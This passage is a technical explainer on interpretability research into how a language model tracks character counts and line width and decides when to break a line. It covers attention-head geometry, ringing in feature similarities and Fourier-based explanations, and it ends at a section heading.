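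To measure the improvement, Gurnee and colleagues projected the summed head outputs onto the count probes and took the count with the highest value as the prediction. The five layer-0 heads gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers gave 0.97. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would fall from about 11 characters to between 7 and 8. The linear regression after layer 1 had a smaller error of about 5, but the two aren't directly comparable because the regression used the whole residual stream and was fitted to give the best linear prediction.

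The improvement may occur because a layer-1 head can combine estimates from several tokens, and some of their errors cancel. The gain would be limited, since neighbouring tokens are in the same line and share much of their error. A head that counts tokens will tend to make larger errors in longer lines, because more tokens of unknown length have passed. This may contribute to the coarser representation of high counts, though the researchers don't test this.

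The evidence for the algorithm comes mainly from weights, attention patterns and average outputs, which agree well. The researchers' choice of texts affects the products of weights only through the training of the probes. But other models may count later in the network. When T-Tech probed seven open-weight models, the layer from which a linear probe best predicted the count was never one of the first two.

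### Measuring the line width

The model has to measure finished lines to get the line width, and it does this on the newline tokens. Haiku has a separate family of features that activate on newlines and respond to the number of characters since the previous newline. Like the count features, each covers a limited range.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model seems to compute these lengths with a similar distributed algorithm but a partly different set of heads. The heads probably differ because the sink has to work differently. On an ordinary token, a head can attend to the most recent newline. When the current token is itself a newline, the most recent newline is that token, at a distance of zero, so the head has to skip it and attend to the one before to measure the line that has just ended.

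In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their prompts contained two random strings of equal length, each between backticks, followed by a third string for the model to continue. The model tended to predict a closing backtick once the third string was about as long as the others. In prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, the researchers then replaced the activations on the first two closing backticks with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model now predicted the closing backtick at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when it saw the shorter strings themselves. The information about length was therefore on the closing delimiter, which has the same role here as the newline in wrapped text.

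How Haiku combines the lengths of several lines is unknown. Gurnee and colleagues mention two possibilities. The model could take the longest line in the document, or it could keep a moving average in which recent lines count more:

$$m_n = \beta\, m_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\, L_n ,$$

where $L_n$ is the length of line $n$ and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. For the aluminum prompt, with finished lines of 49 and 47 characters, the longest-line rule gives a width of 49, and a moving average that starts from the first line with $\beta = 0.5$ gives 48. Since no line can exceed the width, the longest line gets closer to the true value as the document goes on, while an average stays too low. An average would adapt, however, if the text switched to narrower lines halfway through, and the longest-line rule would not. The experiment of Dunefsky and colleagues can't distinguish these rules even for Llama, because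 the first two strings always had the same length and the researchers patched both delimiters at once.

Another family of features in Haiku responds to how far short of the line width a line ended. This helps predict the first word of the next line, because a line that ended 9 characters early must have been followed by a word too long for that space. Computing the shortfall requires a width other than that line's own length, so the model presumably draws on earlier lines as well as the latest one.

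### Distracting the heads

If the heads measure a line by attending to the newline where it began, text that draws their attention elsewhere should disturb the measurement. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such text by checking what else the important counting heads do across a wider range of data. Some heads that normally attend from a newline to the previous newline attended to the string "@@" instead. This string occurs in git diffs, which show the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, a pair of these markers encloses line numbers, and a line of code may follow the second marker. It can make sense to count that line from the marker, since the line numbers aren't part of the code.

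The researchers then put "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the line lengths. The heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the newline, which disrupted the prediction of a newline at the end.

To test whether any nonsense in the middle of a sentence would have this effect, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same two positions. Most changed the newline's probability moderately from its original 0.79 and left the newline as the top prediction. Half of the strings repeated one character, which made no clear difference. A few strings had a large effect, and most of these were delimiters or other strings from code, such as ">>", "}}", "||" and "@@". Strings that drew the counting heads' attention further from its usual target tended to change the newline's probability more.

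This correlation supports the claim that these heads matter for the decision to break the line. It is stronger evidence than the "@@" result alone, because the researchers had selected "@@" for its effect on attention, and the relationship also holds for other strings. But the insertions may also have had other effects. For example, "}}" suggests that the text is code, which could change how the model predicts both line breaks and the next word. This change of context might then explain both the shift in attention and the drop in the newline's probability. A more direct test would be to insert the string, hold the heads' attention at its original values, and check whether the newline prediction recovers.

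The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. If the model measures a finished line from the "@@", it underestimates the line width, and a newline should become more likely. If it measures the current line from the "@@", it overestimates the remaining space, and a newline should become less likely. A change in the newline's probability doesn't by itself show which measurement went wrong.

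In a second, clearer version of the experiment, the model had to say directly which of two texts was shorter, as a multiple-choice question. With an "@@" inserted in the longer text, the model could choose that text as the shorter one, regardless of the order of the options. But when the part after the "@@" was longer than the other text, the model chose the other text, as expected if it measured the text from the "@@" onwards.

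Gurnee and colleagues call these cases "visual illusions" and compare them to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. They suggest that both may come from misapplying a learned expectation, which could be about perspective and depth for people and about the role of "@@" in diffs for Haiku. They don't claim a direct analogy, and the comparison seems loose. A person looking at the Müller-Lyer figure can see where the line begins and ends but still misjudges its length, whereas Haiku may have measured the length after the "@@" quite well but started from the wrong place.

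## How the model compares count with line width and decides to break

A few attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads*, compare the character count on the current token with the line lengths on the newline tokens. A boundary head attends to the previous newline when the character count gets close to the line width, and its output activates features that respond to how much room is left on the line. Later layers combine these features with a prediction of the next word to determine whether to break the line.

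### Finding a boundary head

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, several edges ran from features on the previous newline to features that predict a newline. But an ordinary attribution graph takes each head's attention pattern as given, so it doesn't show why a head attended to the newline. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for finding out. Before the softmax, the attention score is a product of the vectors on the two tokens. If each vector is roughly a sum of dictionary features, the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

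$$x_q W_{QK}\, x_k^{\mathsf T} \approx \sum_m \sum_n f_m(x_q)\, f_n(x_k)\; d_m W_{QK}\, d_n^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the vectors on the query and key tokens, $f_m(x)$ is the activation of feature $m$, and $d_m$ is its direction. The full sum also has terms for constant offsets and reconstruction error. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention score.

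For the edges into the newline prediction, the top query feature responded to character counts of 35 to 50, and the top key feature responded to a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, so the head was matching a count with a slightly larger width. Several counting features were often active at once with different strengths, so the researchers suspected that the features approximated a continuous curve. With ten features for the count and ten for the width, there would also be 100 pairs to list, and it would be hard to tell from them whether the head follows one rule at all widths.

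### How the head twists the curves

To look at the curves directly, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, one for each value, as they had for character count. They multiplied the count probes' weight vectors by the head's query matrix $W_Q$ and the width probes' weight vectors by its key matrix $W_K$, which puts both sets in the space where the head takes inner products. They then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

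Write $i$ for the character count and $k$ for the line width. In the residual stream, the probe for a count of $i$ was most similar to the probe for a width of $k = i$, but even there the cosine similarity was only about 0.25. The two curves therefore lie in largely separate subspaces. In the query-key space of the boundary head, the highest similarity was about 1, and it occurred at widths slightly larger than the count:

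$$k = i + \varepsilon$$

For comparison, the researchers put the same probes through a random head from the same layer and found almost no relationship between the two sets.

The boundary head's QK circuit maps the character-count and line-width curves into the same subspace and shifts one along the other by a few characters. Gurnee and colleagues call this a twist, because in three-dimensional plots one curve looks like a rotated copy of the other. The shift makes the newline's attention score highest when the count is $\varepsilon$ characters short of the width. It applies all along the curve, so the same head can detect the end of a 60-character line and of a 120-character line.

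The mechanism also works for other separators, such as double newlines and the vertical bars in tables, because the QK circuit handles the distance while the OV circuit copies the type of separator.

The similarities also help show whether the model uses the curve or only one direction in it, which patching the character count left open. If the head read the count along a single direction, $W_Q$ would map all 150 count probes onto one line. For a given width, the cosine similarity would then be the same for every count, apart from its sign. The peak can move with the width only if the head uses several dimensions of the count.

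The evidence from weights has some limits. Cosine similarity ignores vector lengths, which affect attention scores, and the probes' weight vectors are not the activations that the head receives. Kamath and colleagues point out that in models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding token order, the score depends on the positions of the two tokens as well as on their residual streams. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the boundary heads attend to the newline in text, for tokens with fewer than 40 characters left in the line. Each head's response peaked at its own distance from the end of the line, as predicted from the weights.

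Other heads in Haiku also match things that are not similar in the residual stream. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head that attends from a country to places that are not in it. Countries and their own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 in the head's query-key space. For cities elsewhere, the similarity in that space is close to zero. The researchers tested the head on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The boundary head's QK circuit also changes which vectors match, but it shifts the match by a few characters instead of reversing it.

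*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different method. It splits the query-key space of attention heads into low-dimensional components and reports that attention scores are high when query and key features align within these components.

### A simplified example

The following model is much simpler than Haiku, but it shows how a rotation can compare two numbers. Place the counts and the widths on a circle with a period of 160 characters, so that each character corresponds to an angle of $360°/160 = 2.25°$. A count of $i$ is then the point

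$$(\cos 2.25°i,\; \sin 2.25°i),$$

and a width of $k$ is the same expression with $k$ in place of $i$. The query matrix rotates the count forward by five characters, or 11.25°. The inner product of two points on a circle of radius 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so the score is

$$\cos\big(2.25° \cdot (i + 5 - k)\big).$$

The score depends only on $k - i$, the number of characters remaining, so the same rotation works for every width. With $k = 50$, the score is 1 at a count of 45, where five characters remain. It is 0.83 at 30 and 0.20 at 10. The peak is in the right place but very broad, so a line with 20 characters left gets nearly the same score as one with five.

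Adding a second circle with a period of 40 characters, or 9° per character, makes the peak sharper. The code now has four dimensions, the query matrix rotates both circles by five characters, and the score is the sum of two cosines. The score is 2 at a count of 45 and drops to 0.12 at 30. It rises again to 0.90 at 10, because a difference of 35 characters is almost a full turn of the second circle. This unwanted rise is an example of ringing, which Gurnee and colleagues also observe in the boundary heads' inner products. They say the softmax makes the model robust to it.

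The softmax compares the scores of different keys for the same query, so the echo is harmless only if some other token has a higher score at that point. To see how this could work, suppose that one other token always has a score of 1.5, and that the head multiplies all scores by 10 before the softmax. The newline then gets the following share of the attention:

| Count | Characters remaining | Score, one circle | Score, two circles | Attention on newline |
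|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 1% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | under 1% |
| 30 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.12 | under 1% |
| 38 | 12 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 30% |
| 42 | 8 | 0.99 | 1.88 | 98% |
| 45 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 99% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.69 | 87% |

The echo is strongest at a count of about 7, where its score is half that of the true peak and the newline gets only 1 percent of the attention. As the number of characters remaining falls from 12 to 8, the newline's share jumps from 30 to 98 percent. It is less clear how real boundary heads divide their attention. Kamath and colleagues note that their method explains individual scores but doesn't automatically show the competition between them. Nine months later, Luger and colleagues still listed this competition as something they had not studied.

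Real documents also have more than one newline. In the aluminum prompt, the two finished lines have 49 and 47 characters, so their newlines would both match a count in the low or middle forties. But wrapped prose also has short lines at the ends of paragraphs. If such a line has 20 characters and its newline carries only that length, a head with an offset of 5 would respond to it at a count of 15 in the next paragraph, far from the margin. This problem would not arise if each newline carried an estimate of the width for the whole document. The rewrapped test texts provide little evidence about this, because the researchers removed the paragraph endings along with the original newlines.

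### Why a straight line would not work

Suppose instead that the model stored the count as $i$ times a direction $u$ and the width as $k$ times a direction $v$. Any QK circuit would then give the score

$$(i\,u)\, W_{QK}\, (k\,v)^{\mathsf T} = s\, i\, k,$$

where $s$ is a constant. With $s = 1$ and a width of 50, the score is 500 at a count of 10, 2,250 at 45 and 2,500 at 50. It rises steadily and has no peak. It also depends on the width in the wrong way, since a quarter-full line in a document with a width of 100 gets a score of 2,500 as well. No threshold on this score could detect the end of the line in both documents. Adding constants to the count and the width doesn't help, because for any given width the score would still change at a steady rate as the count grows.

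Gurnee and colleagues say the count needs several dimensions partly because a linear map can rotate a curve but can only scale or shift a single number.

The argument rules out a straight line but doesn't single out a circle. A parabola, with $i$ along one direction and $i^2$ along another, would also do, since

$$-(i+\varepsilon-k)^2 = -(i+\varepsilon)^2 + 2(i+\varepsilon)k - k^2$$

is a sum of products that a QK circuit can compute, and it has a single peak at the right place with no echo. However, $i^2$ reaches 22,500 at a count of 150, so the vectors for high counts would be enormously longer than those for low ones. On a circle, they all have the same length.

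### Several heads with different offsets

Haiku has more than one boundary head. They usually come in sets of about three in the same layer, each with a different offset, and several layers have such a set.

A single head can't determine how many characters remain because its response rises and then falls as that number changes. Gurnee and colleagues found that boundary head 0 had similar output with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, although "aluminum." fits only in 17. In the simplified model with two circles, a head with an offset of 11 scores 1.56 at both distances because each is six characters from the peak. A head with an offset of 5 scores 2 at 5 characters and 0.58 at 17, so the two heads' scores together distinguish the distances.

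A head is informative where its output changes quickly, which is on the slopes of its peak rather than at the top. Head 0's output varies a lot between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. Head 1's output varies most between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15. Together, the three heads cover the last 20 characters of the line.

This may also explain why a head would match counts with smaller widths, even though a line shouldn't be longer than the width. In another comparison of three heads, one kept equal counts and widths aligned, one matched each count with larger widths, and one matched it with smaller widths. The score of a head like the last one peaks beyond the end of the line, so it rises quickly over the last few characters. In the simplified model with two circles, the score of a head with an offset of −5 changes by 0.43 as the number of characters remaining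 falls from three to zero. The score of a head with an offset of 0 changes by only 0.12, because it is near its peak, where the curve is flat.

Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes for the number of characters remaining and looked at the heads' outputs in the space of these probes. Two principal components captured 92 percent of the variance. In this plane, each head's output moved almost along a straight line, while the sum of the three outputs followed a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values. The explanation is the same as for the counting heads in layer 0. The researchers say that after finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted that others must exist to supply the curvature.

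Two dimensions are enough here, compared with six for the character count, probably because the range is smaller. The model needs to distinguish 5 characters remaining from 8, but has little need to distinguish 95 from 98.

The resulting *boundary-detecting features* appear about a third of the way through the model. Each is active within a certain range of distances from the end of the line, whatever the next word is. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to boundary cells in mouse brains, which are active when the mouse is a certain distance from a wall.

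The name "boundary head" describes what these heads do in wrapped text, but they may do other things elsewhere. Luger and colleagues studied one of the heads that measure line width and found two other behaviours in ordinary text. Haiku's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first, though strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. It also attends between the parts of long words. The researchers could clearly separate the three behaviours in the head's queries, keys and outputs. The head can therefore measure line width and have other uses, but removing it entirely would be a poor test of its role in line breaking because that would remove the other behaviours too.

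### Removing and replacing the characters remaining

To check that the model uses the two-dimensional representation, Gurnee and colleagues repeated their character-count experiments on it. Removing the two dimensions greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a newline.

The researchers replaced the average activation for 8 characters remaining, the true value in the aluminum prompt, with the average for another number $r$. A model with an exact estimate should break the line when $r$ is below 10, the length of "aluminum.", and write the word otherwise. They could raise or lower the newline prediction by changing $r$.

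This patch locates the information more precisely than the earlier one. Changing the character count could affect the newline through any later component that uses the count, whereas this patch changes the output of the comparison and leaves the count unchanged. The main weakness of both experiments is that each used a single prompt.

Neither patch changes the line width stored on the newline tokens. Changing it would test whether the boundary heads then respond at a different count. Dunefsky and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama, in which new activations on the closing backticks changed where the model ended a string. But that experiment used a different model and task, and its result doesn't show whether the heads involved rotate a curve.

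### Deciding whether the next word fits

The characters remaining are only half of what the decision needs. Write $r$ for the characters remaining and $\ell$ for the length of the next word, including the space before it and any punctuation attached to it. The rule is then to break the line if the next word is longer than the space left:

$$\ell > r$$

Gurnee and colleagues give the condition for a line break as $i - j \ge 0$, where $i$ is the number of characters remaining and $j$ is the length of the next token. As written, this is the condition for the next token to fit on the line. It must be a mistake, because the features they describe follow the rule above.

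One group of these features, the *break predictors*, activates only if the most likely next token is longer than the remaining space, and makes a newline more likely. The most influential feature in the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt is a break predictor. Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a boundary-detecting feature.

The *break suppressors* make a newline less likely when the next token only just fits. They probably keep the model from breaking the line too early, since the boundary-detecting features are active near the end of the line even when the next word is short.

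Some features of both kinds also lower the probability of long tokens in general. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this protects against a wrong guess about the next word, since any word that comes next on the line has to be short.

To see how later layers could compute the comparison, the researchers averaged activations at about 90 percent of the model's depth for each number of characters remaining from 1 to 15 and, separately, for each next-token length from 1 to 15. They then ran PCA on the two sets of averages together. The sets lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each followed a path that curved only moderately. The researchers think this simple shape may be enough because there are so few values to distinguish.

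If the paths were perfectly straight, the average for $r$ characters remaining would be $r\,a$ and the average for a next token of length $\ell$ would be $\ell\, b$, with $a$ and $b$ as perpendicular directions. An activation that contains both is their sum. Taking its inner product with a suitable vector gives the difference between the two numbers:

$$(r\,a + \ell\, b)\cdot\left(\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert^2} - \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\right) = \ell - r$$

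The points where this is zero form a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions, separating cases where the word fits from cases where it is too long. A single dictionary feature or neuron can detect which side an activation is on, so no further rotation is needed.

If both numbers lay along the same direction, the sum would contain only $r + \ell$. Eight characters remaining and a word of ten would then look the same as ten characters remaining and a word of eight, although only the first requires a newline. A plane can separate the cases that need a newline from those that don't whenever the two directions aren't parallel, even if they aren't perpendicular. But if the angle between them is small, a little noise can push an activation to the wrong side. Exactly opposite directions would also work, because the sum would then be the difference itself, but later layers could no longer recover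 either number separately.

Gurnee and colleagues added the two averages in every pair and found that a plane separates the pairs that require a newline from the others. They then applied this plane to individual activations from real data, using only three dimensions, and got an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen token before a newline scores higher than a randomly chosen token before something else. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1.

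The remaining errors have at least two causes. Three dimensions don't contain everything the model represents about the two lengths. The researchers also used the true next word to compute their averages, while the model has only a prediction, which may be wrong. The 0.91 is hard to judge without knowing how many tokens were near the margin, since tokens far from it are easy to classify.

The plane's accuracy, like that of any probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information this way. The attribution graph is some evidence that it does, because the break predictor in the aluminum prompt combines a feature for the end of the line with one for the next word. Gurnee and colleagues say that the linear separation was "clearly a part of the story" but that some complexity must be missing.

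### Words of several tokens and competing words

One gap is how the model handles words of more than one token. According to Luger and colleagues, Haiku's tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". With the space before it, the first token has 10 characters and the whole word has 17. If 12 characters remain, the first token fits but the word doesn't, so the model has to break the line before it writes either part. If it compared the remaining space only with the length of the next token, it would wrongly continue the line.

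Punctuation can cause the same problem. "Aluminum" and the space before it take up nine characters, so if nine remain on the line, the word fits but the full stop after it doesn't.

In at least one case, Haiku can take into account more than the next token. Its vocabulary includes markers with no width, such as one that capitalises the first letter of the following token. A newline can't come between the marker and its word, so the model has to decide whether to break the line before the marker. Break predictors are sometimes active around such markers if the next word is too long for the line. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how the model gets the length of that word, or whether it does something similar for words like "interpretability".

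Another gap is what happens when several next words are plausible. Suppose that eight characters remain, and that without a margin the model would give a ten-character word a probability of 0.6 and a five-character word a probability of 0.4. The ideal prediction moves the probability of every word that doesn't fit to the newline:

$$P(\text{newline}) = \sum_{w:\ \ell(w) > r} p(w)$$

The newline would then get a probability of 0.6, and the shorter word would keep its 0.4. A model that used only the most likely word to decide would assign nearly all the probability to the newline.

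Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku redistributes probability in this way by comparing its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The predictions were quite different, so the researchers conclude that the model doesn't seem to use this mechanism. The comparison is only suggestive, because removing the newlines also changes what kind of document the text appears to be, which could affect the probabilities of words short enough to fit on the line. The features that lower the probability of all long tokens would have a partly similar effect, but they don't depend on how likely each word was originally.

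The study also leaves open how Haiku handles uncertainty about its count. When a small error in the count could decide whether a word fits, a good predictor would split its probability between breaking the line and continuing it. Gurnee and colleagues did not examine whether the boundary heads use the length of the count vector, which may indicate confidence in the count. They also set aside special cases such as LaTeX footnotes and Markdown links.

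## Why the curve bends and ripples

A boundary head can shift a count by rotation even if the count lies on a plain circle, yet Haiku's count follows a curve that twists through about six dimensions. There are two kinds of explanation for the extra bends. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the shape is useful because it keeps many values distinguishable in few dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces similar curves to the statistics of text and finds them even in simple models that learn only which words occur near each other.

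### The cost of a line and of separate directions

With 150 perpendicular directions, one for each count, the model could distinguish all the counts, but a single number would take up 150 dimensions of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues add that this code would not be robust to noise in the estimate. If the heads wrote the vector for 43 instead of 42, that vector would be perpendicular to the correct one, whereas on a curve the two would be close together.

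A straight line needs only one dimension, but it separates adjacent counts poorly. Later layers can distinguish adjacent counts only if the gap between their vectors exceeds the noise. If that gap must be at least $\delta$, the points for 1 and 150 are at least $149\,\delta$ apart, so some vectors must be much longer than others. Making the vectors longer wouldn't help much, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer's computation, which leaves mainly the direction. A straight line of any length covers an angle of at most 180° from the origin, or about 1.2° between neighbours on average for 150 counts. A circle around the origin doubles this to 2.4°, and a curve that bends through more dimensions can be longer still.

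### How ringing arises

Gurnee and colleagues start from the similarities that an ideal code would have. Place $n$ counts evenly around a circle, which avoids the complication of two ends. Each count gets a unit vector that is similar to its neighbours' vectors and perpendicular to all the others. The similarity between counts $i$ and $j$ then depends only on the distance between them,

$$X_{ij} = f(i-j),$$

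where $f$ is a narrow peak. Each row of this matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix *circulant*. With $n$ dimensions, a code can have exactly these similarities.

The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are sine and cosine waves around the circle. The eigenvalue $\lambda_q$ for the waves that complete $q$ cycles per turn is the Fourier coefficient of $f$ at that frequency, so

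$$f(s) = \frac1n\Big(\lambda_0 + 2\lambda_1\cos\frac{2\pi s}{n} + 2\lambda_2\cos\frac{4\pi s}{n} + \dots\Big).$$

The best least-squares approximation in only $k$ dimensions keeps the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For a smooth peak, these are the waves with the lowest frequencies. Without the higher frequencies, the peak gets wider and ripples, known in signal processing as ringing, appear on both sides of it.

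For a very narrow peak, the first few eigenvalues are almost equal. Suppose the code keeps the constant and the first two frequencies with equal weight, which takes five dimensions. A count at angle $\theta$ on the circle then has the vector

$$\phi(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos 2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin 2\theta\big),$$

and two counts separated by an angle $\Delta$ have a similarity of

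$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta}{5}.$$

If 150 counts make up one full turn, the similarities are:

| Angle between the counts | Characters apart | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 36° | 15 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 30 | 0 |
| 108° | 45 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 60 | 0 |
| 180° | 75 | 0.2 |

The similarity can't fall to zero and stay there, because a constant plus waves at two frequencies is zero at no more than four points per turn. The second frequency also explains the ripples in three-dimensional plots. In the coordinates $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$, the curve is a circle that rises and falls twice per turn.

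The extra frequency improves the resolution. On a sphere of radius 1, this curve is $\sqrt2$ times as long as a circle, so the average angle between neighbouring counts increases from 2.4° to 3.4°. A third frequency, for a total of seven dimensions, makes the curve twice as long as the circle and increases the angle to 4.8°.

Haiku's count shows the same pattern. The average response of each of the 150 count probes peaks at its own count, falls off and then rebounds. Gurnee and colleagues see the rebound as two faint bands on each side of the main one. They find similar ringing in the cosine similarities between the mean activations, between the probes' weight vectors and between the decoder directions of the dictionary features. The ringing is interference between features. Features for separate ranges of counts could have perpendicular directions if there were enough dimensions, but in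 six dimensions they have to overlap.

Negative similarities alone are weak evidence for this explanation. Subtracting the mean from a set of vectors makes each vector's inner products with the whole set add up to zero, so some have to be negative. The rise in similarity at larger distances is more informative, because on a plain circle centred on the origin, similarity falls steadily from 1 to −1 as points get farther apart.

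A small number of dimensions doesn't force the similarity below zero either. With eigenvalues in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 instead of equal ones, the five-dimensional code has a similarity of

$$\frac{3 + 4\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta}{9},$$

which touches zero at 120° and rises to only 0.11 at 180°. But its main peak is wider. Strong ringing is therefore the price of a sharp peak in few dimensions, and a representation that gets sharper should also ring more. Gurnee and colleagues found this in Haiku: as the count gets sharper from layer 0 to layer 3, the secondary rings get higher.

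### Points on a sphere

The eigenvector construction assumes that the model finds the best approximation to one particular matrix. To see whether ripples also arise without this assumption, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on the unit sphere in six dimensions, numbered in a loop so that the last point was next to the first. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side in this order, a range they chose to match the error of the count probes, and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the matrix of their inner products showed two rings.

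In the simulation, shrinking the attractive zone or adding dimensions gave the curve more bends and stronger ringing. With many points and a very small zone, the curve comes close to filling the space. In three dimensions, it resembles the seam of a baseball. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) found similar curves for colours, dates and years. The simulation sometimes gets stuck in a worse arrangement. The published force rule may contain a mistake, because as printed it becomes repulsive beyond the third neighbour, well inside the zone that is supposed to be attractive.

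The forces in the simulation keep neighbours close and everything else apart, which are the two aims in the usefulness argument. The simulation therefore shows that these aims produce ripples without any Fourier analysis, but it doesn't show that Haiku's training imposes the same aims.

### Sliding the curve along itself

The simulated curve lacks one property that the boundary heads rely on. They compare counts with widths at a fixed offset, so a single linear map has to move every point on the curve by the same number of characters. A generic bent curve doesn't allow this, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, but the Fourier construction does. For each frequency $q$, moving a point by an angle $\alpha$ changes its coordinates to

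$$\begin{aligned}
\cos q(\theta+\alpha) &= \cos q\alpha\,\cos q\theta - \sin q\alpha\,\sin q\theta,\\
\sin q(\theta+\alpha) &= \sin q\alpha\,\cos q\theta + \cos q\alpha\,\sin q\theta.
\end{aligned}$$

The new coordinates are weighted sums of the old ones, and the weights don't depend on $\theta$. The map rotates the plane of the first frequency by $\alpha$ and the plane of the second by $2\alpha$, as in the two-circle example of the boundary heads. This moves every point the same distance along the curve.

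Conversely, a curve that can slide like this nearly always has to consist of sinusoids. Suppose a linear map $A$ takes each of $n$ points on a closed curve to the next. Then $A^n$ returns every point to where it started, so the eigenvalues of $A$ on the space the points span are $n$-th roots of 1, and in a suitable basis every coordinate is a sine or cosine wave. The character count curve is open, since 150 is not next to 1, and open curves that slide can have other shapes. The parabola from the previous section can also slide along itself, and so can an exponential, but both change the length of the vectors. If the lengths have to stay roughly constant over a long range, only sinusoids are left.

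Gurnee and colleagues tested how well sinusoids describe the curve in Haiku. Fourier components explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain the most. Some loss was likely, because the construction spaces the counts evenly, while Haiku represents high counts more coarsely than low ones. But low-frequency waves fit almost any smooth curve fairly well, so the result doesn't distinguish the Fourier construction from other smooth curves.

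Modell and colleagues suggest another reason extra dimensions could be useful. Each layer first applies linear maps to the residual stream, and the shape of a curve determines which functions of the value a linear map can read. A simple arc is enough for reading the value itself. To make all polynomials up to order $p$ readable, the curve has to wind through $p+2$ dimensions. On this view, the bends let later layers read more functions of the value, which would include the distance to the margin.

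### Curves from word statistics

Karkada and colleagues start from the data instead of the task. They study word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together within a short window. Earlier work had shown that these models learn the top eigenvectors of the matrix

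$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often.

The central assumption concerns words that have positions $x_i$ on some continuum, such as the months of the year. How often two of them occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them:

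$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,\tilde C\big(|x_i - x_j|\big)$$

If the association between two months depended only on how far apart they are, January and March would be as strongly associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this property *translation symmetry* and find that it describes real text well for months and historical years.

For the months, which form a closed cycle, the assumption makes $M$ circulant, and the algebra is the same as in the ringing argument. The principal components of the word vectors are sine and cosine waves over the year, with amplitudes given by the Fourier coefficients of the co-occurrence function. In real text, this function falls off roughly exponentially with distance, as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$. If the positions run from −1 to 1 and the frequencies are $k_n = \pi n$, the amplitudes are

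$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}.$$

The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle, and the ripples appear only from the third component on.

Years don't form a cycle, so the matrix is no longer circulant. For the exponential function, Karkada and colleagues could still work out the eigenvectors. The components are alternately sines and cosines, and the formula for the amplitudes stays the same, but the waves no longer fit into the range a whole number of times. The odd-numbered frequencies, for example, satisfy

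$$k_n = \frac{(n+1)\pi}{2} - \arctan(\sigma k_n).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the first four components complete about 0.65, 1.05, 1.56 and 2.02 cycles over the range, with amplitudes of 0.63, 0.41, 0.28 and 0.22. Together they form an open, rippled curve. Plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the figure that two combined oscillations trace. The researchers found such curves in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and their formulas also matched the internal representations of a large language model.

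The same theory explains why linear probes can recover years so well. A straight line is a sum of sinusoids, so a weighted sum of the components approximates the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a periodic continuum in one dimension, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of components.

### When the months no longer occur together

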